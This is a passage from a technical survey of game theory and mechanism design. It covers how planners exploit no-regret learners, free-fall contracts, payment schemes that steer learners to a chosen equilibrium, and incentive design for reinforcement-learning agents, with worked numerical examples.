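A player can exploit a learner in other games too. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that, under mild conditions, a player who plans ahead can earn arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value $V$ per round against any no-regret learner. $V$ is the most the player could get per round by committing to one mixed strategy. The player uses its Stackelberg strategy, adjusted slightly so that the learner strictly prefers the response the player wants. Any other response then lowers the learner's expected payoff by at least a fixed amount, so a no-regret learner can choose one in only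 a vanishing share of rounds.

Sometimes the planner can do better than $V$. The following game is Deng and colleagues' example, with their small number set to 0.02. The planner chooses the row, and its payoff comes first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.02 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the planner commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle and the planner loses 2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it earns at most 0 on average. So $V = 0$.

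Now suppose the planner plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500. After the first half, the learner's totals are 10 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. Ten rounds of Bottom erase Left's lead, and the learner switches to Right. Middle would now be a better choice, but its total rises by only 1 a round and doesn't catch up until the very end. The planner earns 2 in each of about 490 rounds, an average of nearly 1 a round over all 1,000.

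The learner ends up with about zero, and no single action would have earned it more. However, it would have gained about 490 by playing Middle every time it played Right. That gain is its swap regret, the measure proposed for auditing sellers' prices. In general, if the learner played $i_t$ in round $t$, and action $i$ would have earned $r_{i,t}$, its swap regret is

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( r_{\pi(i_t),t} - r_{i_t,t} \big),$$

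where $\pi$ can be any rule that assigns a replacement to each action (possibly the action itself). Ordinary regret only considers rules that replace every action with the same one.

Deng and colleagues prove that no planner can earn more than $V$ a round in the long run from a learner whose swap regret per round goes to zero. We can see why by grouping the rounds by the learner's action and averaging the planner's play within each group. If the action in a group were not a best response to that average, the learner could gain by swapping it for another action throughout the group. Because swap regret per round vanishes, this can happen in only a negligible share of rounds. In the rest, the learner's action would still be a best response if the planner had committed to the average from the start, so the planner earns at most $V$ a round.

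A learner with only two actions gets this protection from ordinary no-regret learning. Swapping the two actions gains exactly the sum of what the two one-way replacements gain, and each of those gains is small.

The buyer who overpaid also had only two bids, but it had private information. Its swap regret was zero for each value taken separately. It did not compare across values, as Braverman and colleagues' improved rule does. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, study the same problem in general games where only the learner observes its type, such as its value for an item.

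### A contract that stops paying

Known methods convert any no-regret rule into one without swap regret, so a learner can protect itself. With contracts, though, it may be better off without that protection.

Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, study a principal who sees whether a project succeeds but not how hard the agent worked. They focus on linear contracts, which pay the agent a fixed share of what the principal gains. Each action affects only the current round, unlike in a Markov decision process. In their example, a success is worth 1. High effort costs the agent 1/2 and always succeeds, medium effort costs 1/6 and succeeds half the time, and no effort costs nothing and always fails.

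A share of 1/3 is just enough to make medium effort worthwhile, and a share of 2/3 is just enough for high effort. Either share leaves the principal with 1/3 per round, and no constant share does better. Over 1,200 rounds, the principal earns 400.

Suppose the principal instead offers slightly more than 2/3 for the first 600 rounds and nothing for the remaining 600. In the first half the agent exerts high effort and the principal earns 200. Medium effort would have earned the agent about as much as high effort, 1/6 a round, so the total payoff from each would be about 100 when the pay stops. After that, high effort loses the agent 1/2 a round and medium effort loses it 1/6, so the agent switches to medium effort at once. The total for medium effort takes 600 rounds to fall to zero, which is the total for doing nothing, so the agent works without pay for the whole second half. The principal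 earns another 300 in that half, for a total of 500, and the agent ends up with nothing.

Guruganesh and colleagues use the term free-fall contract for one in which the principal offers the agent a share of the reward at first and later stops paying, after which the agent falls through its levels of effort. They prove that such a contract is optimal against mean-based agents if the principal uses only linear contracts. The agent responds to the average share it has been offered so far, so an early payment affects more rounds than the same payment made late. Finding the best free-fall contract is easy, because the principal only has to compare pairs of shares at which the agent is indifferent between two levels of effort. One is the initial share, and the other is the average share when the interaction ends. If the principal can vary payments for several outcomes independently, it can sometimes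 do better than a free-fall contract.

Both sides can gain from such a contract. Suppose a success is worth 8, and the agent has four levels of effort, with success probabilities of 0, 1/8, 1/2 and 1 and costs of 0, 0.1, 2.5 and 6.1. The best constant share for the principal is 10%, at which the agent chooses the second level, the principal gets 0.9 a round and the agent gets nothing after its costs. Full effort requires a share of 90%, which leaves the principal 0.8 a round.

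But if the principal pays 90% (plus a tiny bonus) for 800 rounds and nothing for the next 100, it earns 640 in the paid rounds and another 400 in the unpaid ones, when the agent drops to the third level. The total is 1,040, compared with 810 under the constant contract. The agent makes 880 in the paid rounds and loses 250 in the unpaid ones, so it keeps 630. The principal would have offered an agent without swap regret the constant 10%, and that agent would have kept nothing.

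The early generosity benefits the principal here because full effort creates far more total value, although the principal's share is no larger at first. Guruganesh and colleagues construct settings with $n$ levels of effort in which the two sides' combined gain grows in proportion to $n$ and the agent's gain grows in proportion to $\log n$. In the full-value auctions, by contrast, a mean-based buyer keeps almost nothing.

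### What the principal has to know

All of these plans depend on knowing when the interaction will end. If the first contract example continues past round 1,200, the agent stops working unless the principal pays again. A share slightly above 1/3 keeps the agent at medium effort and earns the principal the usual 1/3 a round, so the principal keeps its extra 100 but adds nothing to it. Its advantage therefore falls from 25% after 1,200 rounds to 2.5% after 12,000. Guruganesh and colleagues prove more generally that, for any percentage advantage, some range of possible end dates is wide enough that no contract can guarantee that advantage for all of them. If the range is narrower, the principal can still secure some advantage.

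The principal also has to be right that the agent is a mean-based learner, but it doesn't need to know the exact rule, since the same plan works against every such learner. If the agent instead stopped working as soon as the pay stopped, the principal would end up with 200 in the first contract example, half of what a constant share earns. The evidence from Bing doesn't settle how agents learn because, as Cai and colleagues point out, it shows that bidders had little regret but doesn't identify which algorithm they used. A principal could test the agent by cutting its pay briefly and seeing how fast its effort falls.

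### Computing the best plan

For general games, Deng and colleagues recast the planner's task as a control problem in which the learner's running totals are the state and each of the planner's moves shifts them, but they left open how to solve it. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) proved that no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. Under the same condition, every polynomial-time method for planning against a learner that uses multiplicative weights falls short of the best plan by a fixed amount per round in some games.

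Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extend this to a broad class of mean-based learners and to planners that can randomise in every round. Their proof builds games around the puzzle of picking as many points in a network as possible without picking two that are linked. To earn anything from a point, the planner must first spend rounds making the matching learner action attractive. If it prepares two linked points, the learner favours another action that earns the planner nothing. A planner that could find a nearly optimal sequence of moves could therefore solve the puzzle approximately, and even that is NP-hard.

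These are worst-case results about specially constructed games that grow with the number of rounds. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether the difficulty remains after small random changes to the payoffs. The results matter less to a principal that can accept a good plan instead of the best one, because it can compute a Stackelberg strategy efficiently and earn close to $V$ with it. Contracts with two outcomes also have enough structure for the principal to find the optimum.

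### When one side's gain is the other's loss

In a zero-sum game, the planner's long-run average can't exceed the value of the game, because anything above it counts towards the learner's regret. The planner can still collect a surplus that grows more slowly than $T$. Suppose the planner in the earlier coin-matching game wins whatever the learner loses, and the learner uses multiplicative weights with step size $\eta$ (how strongly it reacts to its totals). The planner alternates heads and tails. After each heads, the learner leans towards heads, so the planner earns about $\eta$ by playing tails. This makes the totals equal again, so the next heads earns nothing on average. Over $T$ rounds the surplus is about $\eta T/2$. With $\eta = 0.01$ and 10,000 rounds, the surplus is about 50, or 0.005 a round.

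*No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that this kind of exploitation works against a family of learning rules that includes multiplicative weights. A learner can reduce it by using a smaller step size $\eta$, which makes it react more slowly, but it then takes longer to abandon bad actions and loses an amount proportional to $1/\eta$. The best compromise is a step size of about $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the surplus is then of order $\sqrt{T}$.

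Real learners often work with inaccurate totals and react less strongly over time. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, ask whether this protects them. Under their conditions, a planner that repeats one fixed strategy earns at most a constant surplus, however long the game lasts. A planner that alternates between strategies can still earn a surplus of order $\sqrt{T}$ if the learner stays responsive enough, even without seeing the errors in the learner's totals.

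## Paying players so that they settle on a chosen equilibrium

A seller or employer who faces one no-regret learner can profit from its slow reactions. With several learners, the principal often wants only to get them to settle on the good equilibrium of a game that also has a bad one. The principal can promise to pay them for getting there, and well-chosen promises cost very little.

### Promises that never fall due

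In a stag hunt, two players each choose to hunt stag or hare. A player that hunts hare gets 0.5 whatever the other does. If both hunt stag, each gets 1, but a player that hunts stag alone gets nothing. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Hunting stag is better only if the other player hunts stag more than half the time, so two learners that start out mostly hunting hare drift towards hare and stay there.

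Now an outsider promises 0.52 to anyone who hunts stag alone, and 0.02 to each player when both hunt stag.

| Partner's choice | Hare | Stag, without promises | Stag, with promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | 0.5 | 1 | 1.02 |
| Hare | 0.5 | 0 | 0.52 |

Stag now beats hare by at least 0.02 whatever the partner does, so it is strictly dominant. Suppose that over 1,000 rounds one player switches to stag after round 50 and the other after round 80. The first player collects 0.52 in each of the 30 rounds when it hunts stag alone, or 15.6. Both players collect 0.02 in each of the last 920 rounds, or 18.4 each. The outsider pays 52.4 in total. A flat subsidy of 0.52 each time a player chose stag would have cost it about 972.

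Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, study an outsider whose only power is to commit to non-negative payments that depend on what everyone does. It can't change the rules, force anyone to act, collect money or ban a strategy. The players never use a dominated strategy, and $k$ is the amount the outsider actually has to pay. For such players the 0.02 is unnecessary, because the promise of 0.52 already makes stag dominant. Both hunt stag from the first round and nobody ever hunts it alone, so $k$ is zero.

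This works only if the target is an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 2 by defecting on a partner who cooperates. To keep both players cooperating, the outsider must pay each 2 in every round, so $k$ is 4. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) credits Monderer and Tennenholtz with the general observation that only Nash equilibria can have a $k$ of zero.

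### The steering problem

Learners discover which strategies are dominated only by playing, and the outsider has to pay for their mistakes along the way. In what Zhang, Farina and colleagues call the steering problem, a mediator watches players repeat the same game for $T$ rounds, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It knows the game and a bound $R(T)$ on each player's regret, counting the payments as part of the reward. It has to make the average payment go to zero while the observed outcomes come to match those of the target equilibrium. The mediator needs to know nothing else about how the players learn, whereas the seller's tricks against a single buyer required the buyer to be a mean-based learner.

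If the target assigns each player one definite action, player $i$ receives

$$p_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i \text{ departs from the target,}\\ \alpha & \text{if everyone plays the target,}\\ 1+\alpha & \text{if } i \text{ plays the target and someone else does not.} \end{cases}$$

No payoff exceeds 1, so the extra 1 covers anything a player could lose when others leave the target. If the others play the target, $i$ gains nothing by leaving it, because the target is an equilibrium. In both cases, staying on target is better for $i$ by at least $\alpha$.

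Each round a player spends off target adds at least $\alpha$ to that player's regret, so a player can spend at most about $R(T)/\alpha$ rounds off target. A larger $\alpha$ raises what the mediator pays in every round, but a smaller one lets players stray for longer, and the mediator compensates the others whenever a player strays. If $r = R(T)/T$ is the regret per round, the average payment with $n$ players is at most about $\alpha + nr/\alpha$, ignoring constants. This bound is smallest at $\alpha = \sqrt{nr}$. For standard learners $r$ shrinks like $T^{-1/2}$, so with this $\alpha$ both the average payment and the share of rounds off target shrink like $T^{-1/4}$.

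This process is slow. In the stag hunt, suppose the mediator pays each player $\alpha$ for hunting stag, plus 0.5 if their partner hunts hare, and each player's total regret is at most 100 over 10,000 rounds. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each player may still hunt hare in 10% of rounds, and the mediator may pay each player up to 0.15 per round on average. Reducing both figures tenfold takes 100 million rounds.

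The stag hunt doesn't need such patience, because stag is already better by 0.5 when the partner hunts stag. The mediator can drop the bonus and promise 1 to a lone stag hunter. Stag is then better by 0.5 whatever the partner does, so a regret of 100 allows at most 200 rounds of hare, and each player collects at most 200 in payments over the 10,000 rounds. The bonus is useful for breaking ties, when some other action is just as good as the target action.

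### Why a fixed total is not enough

The average payment per round can shrink towards zero, but Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that the total must keep growing with the length of the game. If the mediator in the stag hunt has only 10 to spend, the players can exhaust its budget and go back to hunting hare. To stop hare from being an equilibrium, the mediator must promise one player more than 0.5 for hunting stag alone. The players can respond by letting that player hunt stag and collect the payment. This can happen fewer than 20 times before the money runs out, and the regret from so few rounds is negligible in a long game. Afterwards both players can hunt hare forever without adding to their regret, because hare is the best reply to hare.

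Players who behave like this are rather contrived. Two multiplicative-weights learners wouldn't behave this way, because once stag has the higher running total for both, each hunts stag more than half the time and so gives the other a reason to keep hunting it. A short burst of payments would be enough for them. The theorem rules out a fixed budget that works against every no-regret learner, and a principal who knows more about the players can reasonably hope to spend less.

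### When the mediator sees only the path of play

In a game with several moves, a strategy includes what a player would do in situations that never come up. If the mediator can see whole strategies, the $T^{-1/4}$ rate still holds, and no single payment has to exceed 3. Usually the mediator sees only the moves the players make, and then no fixed cap on payments per round is enough for every game.

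The counterexample is a stag hunt with $n$ players. Chance picks one of $n+1$ equally likely events. In $n$ of them, a single player acts alone and gets 1/2 for choosing hare and nothing for choosing stag. In the last, all the players hunt together and choose in turn, starting with a random player. Everyone gets 1 if all choose stag, but as soon as one player chooses hare, the hunt ends and everyone gets nothing. Players never know which event they are in. The best equilibrium is for everyone to choose stag, but everyone choosing hare is also an equilibrium.

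When everyone is choosing hare, the mediator can reward a switch to stag in two situations. The first is when a player acts alone, but this also happens in the target equilibrium, so the mediator would keep paying forever. The second is when a player opens a joint hunt with stag and the next player chooses hare. This never happens in the target equilibrium, but a given player gets to open a joint hunt with probability only $1/(n(n+1))$. Choosing hare has an expected advantage of $\tfrac12/(n+1)$, so the payment would have to exceed $n/2$. With 100 players, that is over 50 times the largest payoff in the game.

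The mediator can avoid this problem by letting the largest payment grow with $T$. If everyone stayed on target along the path, each player receives a small payment $\alpha$. If someone strayed, each player that didn't receives a large payment $P$. Players then rarely stray when somebody else does, so each player's incentives are close to what they would be if all the others complied. In that case, complying is best by a margin of $\alpha$. This argument leaves errors of order $1/P$, so $\alpha$ must be at least about that large. But a large $P$ makes mistakes more expensive, which scales up the regret that the mediator has to tolerate.

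Zhang, Farina and colleagues balance these effects by letting $P$ grow like $T^{1/8}$ and $\alpha$ shrink like $T^{-1/8}$. The average payment then shrinks like $T^{-1/8}$, and the gap between play and the target shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants, after 100 million rounds $P$ is 10, the average payment is 0.1 and the gap is 0.01.

In practice, steering seems much easier than these rates suggest. Zhang, Farina and colleagues tested the method on small versions of poker and Battleship, a smuggling game and a ride-sharing game. The players used a standard learning rule for such games, and the researchers kept $P$ fixed while adjusting $\alpha$ during play. In most cases a $P$ of 8 or less brought the players to the exact equilibrium in a finite number of rounds. Larger values of $P$ got them there faster but cost more.

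### Why mixed equilibria need advice

Payments alone can't always steer players to an equilibrium in which they randomise. Suppose two players get 1 each if they choose the same letter, A or B, and lose 1 each if they don't. A third party loses 10 whenever they match, so the mediator would like them to mix half and half, which is an equilibrium. To make a match unstable, the mediator must promise more than 2 to a player who breaks it. Players have no regret if they play an equilibrium of the game with payments in each round, randomising only when no other equilibrium exists. Zhang, Farina and colleagues show that in every round these players either earn more together than they would by mixing half and half or collect a substantial payment.

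The mediator can solve this by doing the randomising itself. It tosses a separate coin for each player and privately recommends A or B. Following the recommendation is then a single definite strategy, which the same payment rule can reward. A player told to choose A expects its partner to choose A or B with equal probability, so it loses nothing by complying, and $\alpha$ gives it a reason to.

A mediator who can also advise players can steer them to any Bayes-correlated equilibrium, meaning any scheme of private recommendations that each player wants to follow if the others do. The prosecutor who designs an investigation to sway a judge uses such a scheme. Classical persuasion assumes that the judge will follow the recommendation, while steering uses payments to give a judge who is still learning a reason to start following it.

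### Learning the players' payoffs by paying them

All of this requires the mediator to know the players' payoffs. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows how it can learn them. The mediator only needs the differences in payoff between a player's own actions, since adding the same amount to the payoff of every action changes no decision. For every player and every combination of actions, it looks for the smallest payment that gets the player to choose its action in that combination. If players never choose actions that repeated elimination of dominated strategies would rule out, the mediator can halve the range of possible values for this payment with each offer.

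No-regret learners are harder to test because their actions also depend on past payments. A player that earlier received a large bonus for hunting stag may still hunt stag only because of that bonus. The mediator therefore labels its tests with signals, and the players must have low regret under each signal separately, for example by running a separate learning algorithm for each signal. The number of rounds needed grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error the mediator will accept.

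The questioning also costs money. With a single player that never picks a dominated action, the mediator can raise its offer slowly from zero, and the total stays below a fixed amount however precise the answer. This limit no longer holds with several players, because to learn how the others value outcomes in which one player takes an unattractive action, the mediator has to pay that player to keep taking it until the tests are over.

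After learning the payoffs, the principal can steer the players for its own benefit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues let it keep paying indefinitely if the result is worth the money. For example, a principal that values mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma at 10 a round should be willing to pay 4 a round for it. Over $T$ rounds, the principal's average gain is within order $T^{-1/4}$ of the best that signals and payments can sustain. Even a principal that knew the payoffs from the start could exceed that best level only by order $T^{-1/2}$.

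### Games in which much stays hidden

Zhang, Lin and colleagues covered games with one simultaneous move. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends the method to games with several moves and hidden information, where the mediator doesn't know the players' payoffs or what they would have done in situations that play did not reach.

The stag hunt shows how their tests work. Suppose the mediator wants to know how much better hare is than stag for player 1 when player 2 hunts hare. The answer is 0.5, but the mediator knows only that it lies between 0 and 1. It pays player 2 a bonus of 2 for hunting hare. Payoffs differ by at most 1, so player 2 then hunts hare in nearly every round. The mediator then offers player 1 a payment for hunting stag.

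An offer of 0.5, the midpoint of the range, would reveal nothing, because player 1 would be indifferent and could choose any mixture of stag and hare without regret. The mediator therefore tests two offers, 0.25 and 0.75, since at least one must be well away from the true answer. Player 1 mostly hunts hare at 0.25 and mostly hunts stag at 0.75. Allowing for player 1's mistakes, the mediator can narrow the range to roughly 0.2 to 0.8 and test again.

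When a game has several moves, the mediator compares the values of different ways to continue from a given decision. This takes longest for decisions that players seldom reach. The mediator must also protect the player it is testing from unexpected play elsewhere in the game, so it pays that player extra if an opponent departs from the prescribed path.

Yorulmaz and Başar combine such tests with steering. About $T^{3/4}$ of the first $T$ rounds are for testing, which is 1% when $T$ is 100 million. In the rest, the mediator sends advice based on its latest estimates and rewards players who follow it. Up to logarithmic factors, obedience and the mediator's own result approach their targets at the rate $T^{-1/4}$, and average payments fall to zero at the rate $T^{-1/8}$. This solves the problem, left open by Zhang, Farina and colleagues, of finding the best equilibrium while steering players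 towards it and seeing only the path of play. In a simulated stag hunt with slightly different payoffs, the players learned to follow advice almost at once, but the advice was close to random at first and took much longer to settle on stag.

The weak point is the assumption that players learn separately under every label the mediator attaches to a test, since even a modest game needs many labels. A program could be built to do this, but a human trader would presumably carry lessons from one test to the next, and the tests would then measure a mixture of old and new payments. Yorulmaz and Başar call weakening this assumption an important direction for further work.

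Sometimes the players choose quantities, such as how much electricity to use. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) lets the planner charge as well as pay, and under its conditions a linear price is enough. For example, a household whose cost of using $x$ units is $(x-10)^2/2$ would like to use 10. A planner that wants it to use 8 charges 2 for every unit above 8 and pays 2 for every unit below. The household then chooses 8, and no money changes hands.

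If the planner doesn't know the costs, it alternates between random prices, which reveal the costs, and the prices that look best so far. The error in its estimates shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$ with the number of rounds $t$. The "no-regret" in the title describes this planner. The model assumes that households respond to each price with an equilibrium rather than learning.

### Steering by playing

A player may be able to steer a learner without paying anyone. Zhang, Du and Dong (2026), in *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games*, ask when one player, the controller, can use its own moves to bring a learner to any mixed strategy. The strategies of these learners, which include multiplicative weights, depend only on the differences between their actions' cumulative payoffs, so the controller must be able to change those differences in every direction.

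For one learner, Zhang, Du and Dong find the exact condition. The controller needs a mixed strategy that plays each of its actions with positive probability and makes the learner indifferent between all of the learner's actions. The controller's actions must also differ enough in their effects to move all the gaps independently, which is a condition on the rank of the payoff matrix.

Rock-paper-scissors passes both tests. Suppose a multiplicative-weights learner starts by playing each move a third of the time. If the controller plays only scissors for a while, the learner's total for rock rises, its total for paper falls and its total for scissors doesn't change. When rock is 0.5 ahead of scissors and paper 0.5 behind (with a step size of 1), the learner plays rock 51% of the time, scissors 31% and paper 19%. The controller can keep the learner at these frequencies by playing each move a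 third of the time, which adds the same amount to all three totals.

Changing one payoff removes this control. Suppose the learner earns 3 instead of 0 when both play scissors. The controller can then make the learner indifferent only by playing rock two thirds of the time and scissors one third, and never paper. When the controller plays rock or scissors, the learner's total for rock changes by exactly as much as the average of its totals for paper and scissors. When the controller plays paper, the total for rock drops by 1.5 relative to that average. The controller can therefore lower the total for rock relative to that average but can never raise it again.

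Unlike a mediator, the controller makes no payments and can hold the learner at mixed strategies that are not equilibria of the game. But to do so it has to keep playing the neutral strategy, even if this lowers its own payoff. It must also know the game and the family of learning rules, and the results apply to learning in continuous time. For several learners, Zhang, Du and Dong give conditions that are sufficient for control but may not be necessary.

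### What the no-regret assumption leaves out

The steering theorems hold even if the players coordinate. In the argument against a fixed budget, the players work together to use up the mediator's funds. The theorems assume only that the players have low regret, but patient players may not, because they consider how the others would respond to their actions.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator might want both players to defect, as a marketplace wants its sellers to undercut each other. Defecting is dominant, so no-regret learners will learn to do it without payment. But two patient players may keep cooperating under the threat of grim trigger, earning 3 a round each. Always defecting against the same moves would have earned 5, so each has a regret of 2,000 after 1,000 rounds. Neither has a reason to switch, because defecting would end the cooperation. With a discount factor of 0.9, the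 mediator would have to pay each player more than 1.6 a round to make defecting worthwhile. The bonus in the steering rule shrinks towards zero, so it will eventually be too small.

The compensation can even make things worse. In this game's units, the general rule pays about 5 to a player that defects while the other cooperates. If the players take turns defecting, the defector gets 10 each round and the cooperator gets nothing, so each averages 5 a round instead of the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation. The mediator pays 5 a round for as long as the game lasts. Grim trigger sustains this arrangement at any discount factor above about 1/9, while ordinary cooperation needs at least 1/2. The mediator could avoid this problem here by offering no compensation, because defecting is dominant without it. In a game like the stag hunt, however, it needs the compensation to break up the bad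 equilibrium.

Costly punishment falls outside the theorems for the same reason. A seller that prices below cost for months to discipline a rival adds to its regret every day. A no-regret player can do this only in a vanishing share of rounds, but a patient one may find it worthwhile. The same goes for a player that turns down good offers during the mediator's tests to make it seem to need larger payments. A mediator that knows the payoffs can at least check the no-regret assumption by calculating each player's regret from the record of play. If that regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, as it does for the two players taking turns, the guarantees don't apply.

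## Rewards, contracts and information for reinforcement learners

The steering theorems require a bound on each player's regret, but reinforcement learners in long games rarely have one. A neural network that learns by trial and error over thousands of states may never get close to the best fixed policy. Such an agent usually learns by shifting its policy gradually towards recently rewarded actions. A principal that knows how the agent learns can predict how a payment now will change its behaviour later. The principal can also offer contracts to an agent that plans ahead, or leave the rewards unchanged and send information.

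### Looking one learning step ahead

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) adds a planner to a game between learners. The planner observes the players' actions and then hands out extra rewards and fines. Its goal is to maximize the sum of the players' rewards, not counting these payments. Ordinary reinforcement learning is a poor way to train this planner, because each payment comes after the players have acted and can only affect what they learn from those actions.

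Let $\theta_i$ be the parameters of player $i$'s policy, $V_i$ its expected original reward and $V_i^p$ the expected payment from the planner. The player climbs the gradient of the sum with step size $\eta_i$:

$$\Delta\theta_i = \eta_i \nabla_i \big(V_i + V_i^p\big).$$

The planner cares about the total original reward $V$ after everyone has taken this step. For small steps,

$$V(\theta + \Delta\theta) \approx V(\theta) + \sum_i (\Delta\theta_i)^\top \nabla_i V(\theta).$$

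The planner's own parameters $\theta_p$, which determine the payments, enter the right-hand side only through $V_i^p$. Differentiating with respect to them gives

$$\nabla_p V(\theta + \Delta\theta) \approx \sum_i \eta_i \big(\nabla_p \nabla_i V_i^p\big)^\top \nabla_i V.$$

Each term multiplies the effect of the payments on one learner's next step by the effect of that step on the total. The planner adjusts its payments in this direction, the players learn, and the process repeats.

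In one of the games, a prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the players cooperate with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, player 1's expected payoff is $1 - p_1 + 3p_2$ and the expected total for both players is $2 + 2p_1 + 2p_2$. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3.

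Each player has a single parameter, with $p_i = e^{\theta_i}/(1+e^{\theta_i})$, and starts at $p_i = 0.25$. At that point a small increase in $\theta_i$ raises $p_i$ by 0.1875 times as much. Suppose the planner pays $b$ to anyone who cooperates. Raising $b$ by 1 adds $0.1875\,\eta_i$ to the player's next step, and each unit of that step adds $2 \times 0.1875 = 0.375$ to the total. The product, about $0.07\,\eta_i$ per player, is positive, so the planner raises $b$. The players drift towards defection until $b$ passes 1, and then start to cooperate more.

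Baumann and colleagues also charge the planner a small cost for the size of its interventions, whether bonuses or fines. When players cooperate a quarter of the time, a bonus of 1 for cooperating costs an average of 0.25 per player, and a fine of 1 for defecting costs 0.75. Once they cooperate 99% of the time, the bonus costs 0.99 and the fine 0.01. In the experiments, the planner learned to start with bonuses and then switch to fines, which it rarely had to impose.

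### After the planner leaves

The experiments covered three games, with ten runs of each. The table gives the average probability that both players cooperated after 4,000 episodes of learning, and again after another 4,000 with the planner switched off.

| Game | No planner | With planner | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
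| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

After the subsidy is switched off, cooperation lasts in the stag hunt because mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of that game. In the prisoner's dilemma, it disappears almost completely. Mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium in Chicken either, because a lone defector gets 3.5 instead of 3, but mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, and results there varied widely between runs. A temporary subsidy therefore makes sense for getting players out of a bad equilibrium, but it can't keep them at an outcome that each would rather leave.

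The high figures also depend on the planner computing its gradients exactly. When it had to estimate them from samples of play, mutual cooperation dropped to 61% in the prisoner's dilemma, where the average payment per round rose from 0.77 to 3.31, and to 52% in Chicken, where the payment rose from 0.41 to 2.65. Mutual cooperation in the stag hunt still reached 96%, but the average payment rose more than tenfold, to 4.89.

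Baumann and colleagues also tried a planner that could only move rewards from one player to the other. In the stag hunt, cooperation averaged 69% with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points, which is about what ten runs would give if seven reached full cooperation and three reached none. The planner needs to move the players away from mutual defection, but it can't make that outcome worse for both of them at once.

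### Learned incentive functions

These games have one state and two actions. Yang and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to longer games with LIO, a method in which agents learn to reward one another while anticipating how the recipient will learn. LIO only helps if the agents are built with this ability. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) instead have a central designer learn to reward the agents, which remain ordinary learners.

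The designer's incentive function is a neural network that maps the state and the agents' actions to a payment or a tax rate. The agents play an episode, update their policies using rewards that include the incentives, and then play a second episode. The designer measures welfare in the second episode and differentiates back through the agents' update to find how the incentives contributed. Yang and colleagues tried Baumann's method in games with several states, where it became numerically unstable.

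The simplest test is Escape Room. An agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but the door opens only if a certain number of other agents pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. The designer can add up to 2 to an agent's reward, and these payments are subtracted from the designer's score. With five agents and two needed at the lever, the best plan is to pay two agents slightly more than 1 each to pull it. The other three earn 30 in total, and subtracting 2 for the lever and about 2 for the payments leaves about 26. With ten agents and five needed at the lever, the best score is about 40. The learned incentive function came close to the best score in both cases.

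The main baseline was a designer that learns by ordinary reinforcement learning and treats the incentives as its own actions. It succeeded in one run out of eight, and that run used the same random seed as its hyperparameter search. Such a designer gets credit for its incentives at the wrong time, because its score in any episode reflects what the agents learned from earlier ones. It may also get no feedback on its incentives. For example, a reward of 0.9 for pulling the lever is smaller than the penalty for pulling it, so no agent pulls it and the designer gets the same result as if it had offered nothing.

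In Cleanup, agents collect apples that grow faster when an agent clears waste. The learned incentives led one agent to clean while the other collected apples. Under the baseline designer, both agents mostly competed for apples.

Yang and colleagues then let the designer set income taxes in a simulated economy where agents gather materials, trade and build houses. The designer tried to maximise productivity multiplied by a measure of equality. Over four runs, it did better than both the baseline designer and a copy of US federal tax rates. Equality was lower than under the federal rates, but agents produced more, and even less skilled agents had higher incomes because they traded more.

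In a version where the agents had first learned without taxes, the designer found taxes by episode 1,300 that made incomes almost equal, and its score rose sharply. The skilled agents then learned that extra work hardly paid, and activity fell to its lowest point near episode 8,900. The designer later changed its taxes and production recovered. Because the designer looked only one update ahead, it counted the gain in equality but missed most of the lost output, which came many updates later.

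### Contracts for an agent that plans ahead

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) replaces this guesswork about learning with a game between a principal and an agent who both plan ahead. In each state $s$ of a Markov decision process, the principal offers a contract $b$, which promises a payment $b(o) \ge 0$ for each possible outcome $o$. The agent sees the contract and takes an action $a$, which the principal can't observe. The action determines the probabilities of the outcomes, and the outcome determines the probabilities of the next states. The agent receives $r(s,a) + b(o)$ and the principal receives $r^p(s,o) - b(o)$.

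The paper's example amounts to a project with two stages. At each stage the agent can work, which costs it 0.8 and succeeds with probability 0.9, or slack, which costs nothing and succeeds with probability 0.1. A success is worth 14/9 (about 1.56) to the principal. If the principal pays 1 for a success, the agent expects $0.9 - 0.8 = 0.1$ from working and 0.1 from slacking. Assuming the agent breaks this tie by working, the principal expects $0.9 \times (14/9 - 1) = 0.5$ per stage, or 1 in total.

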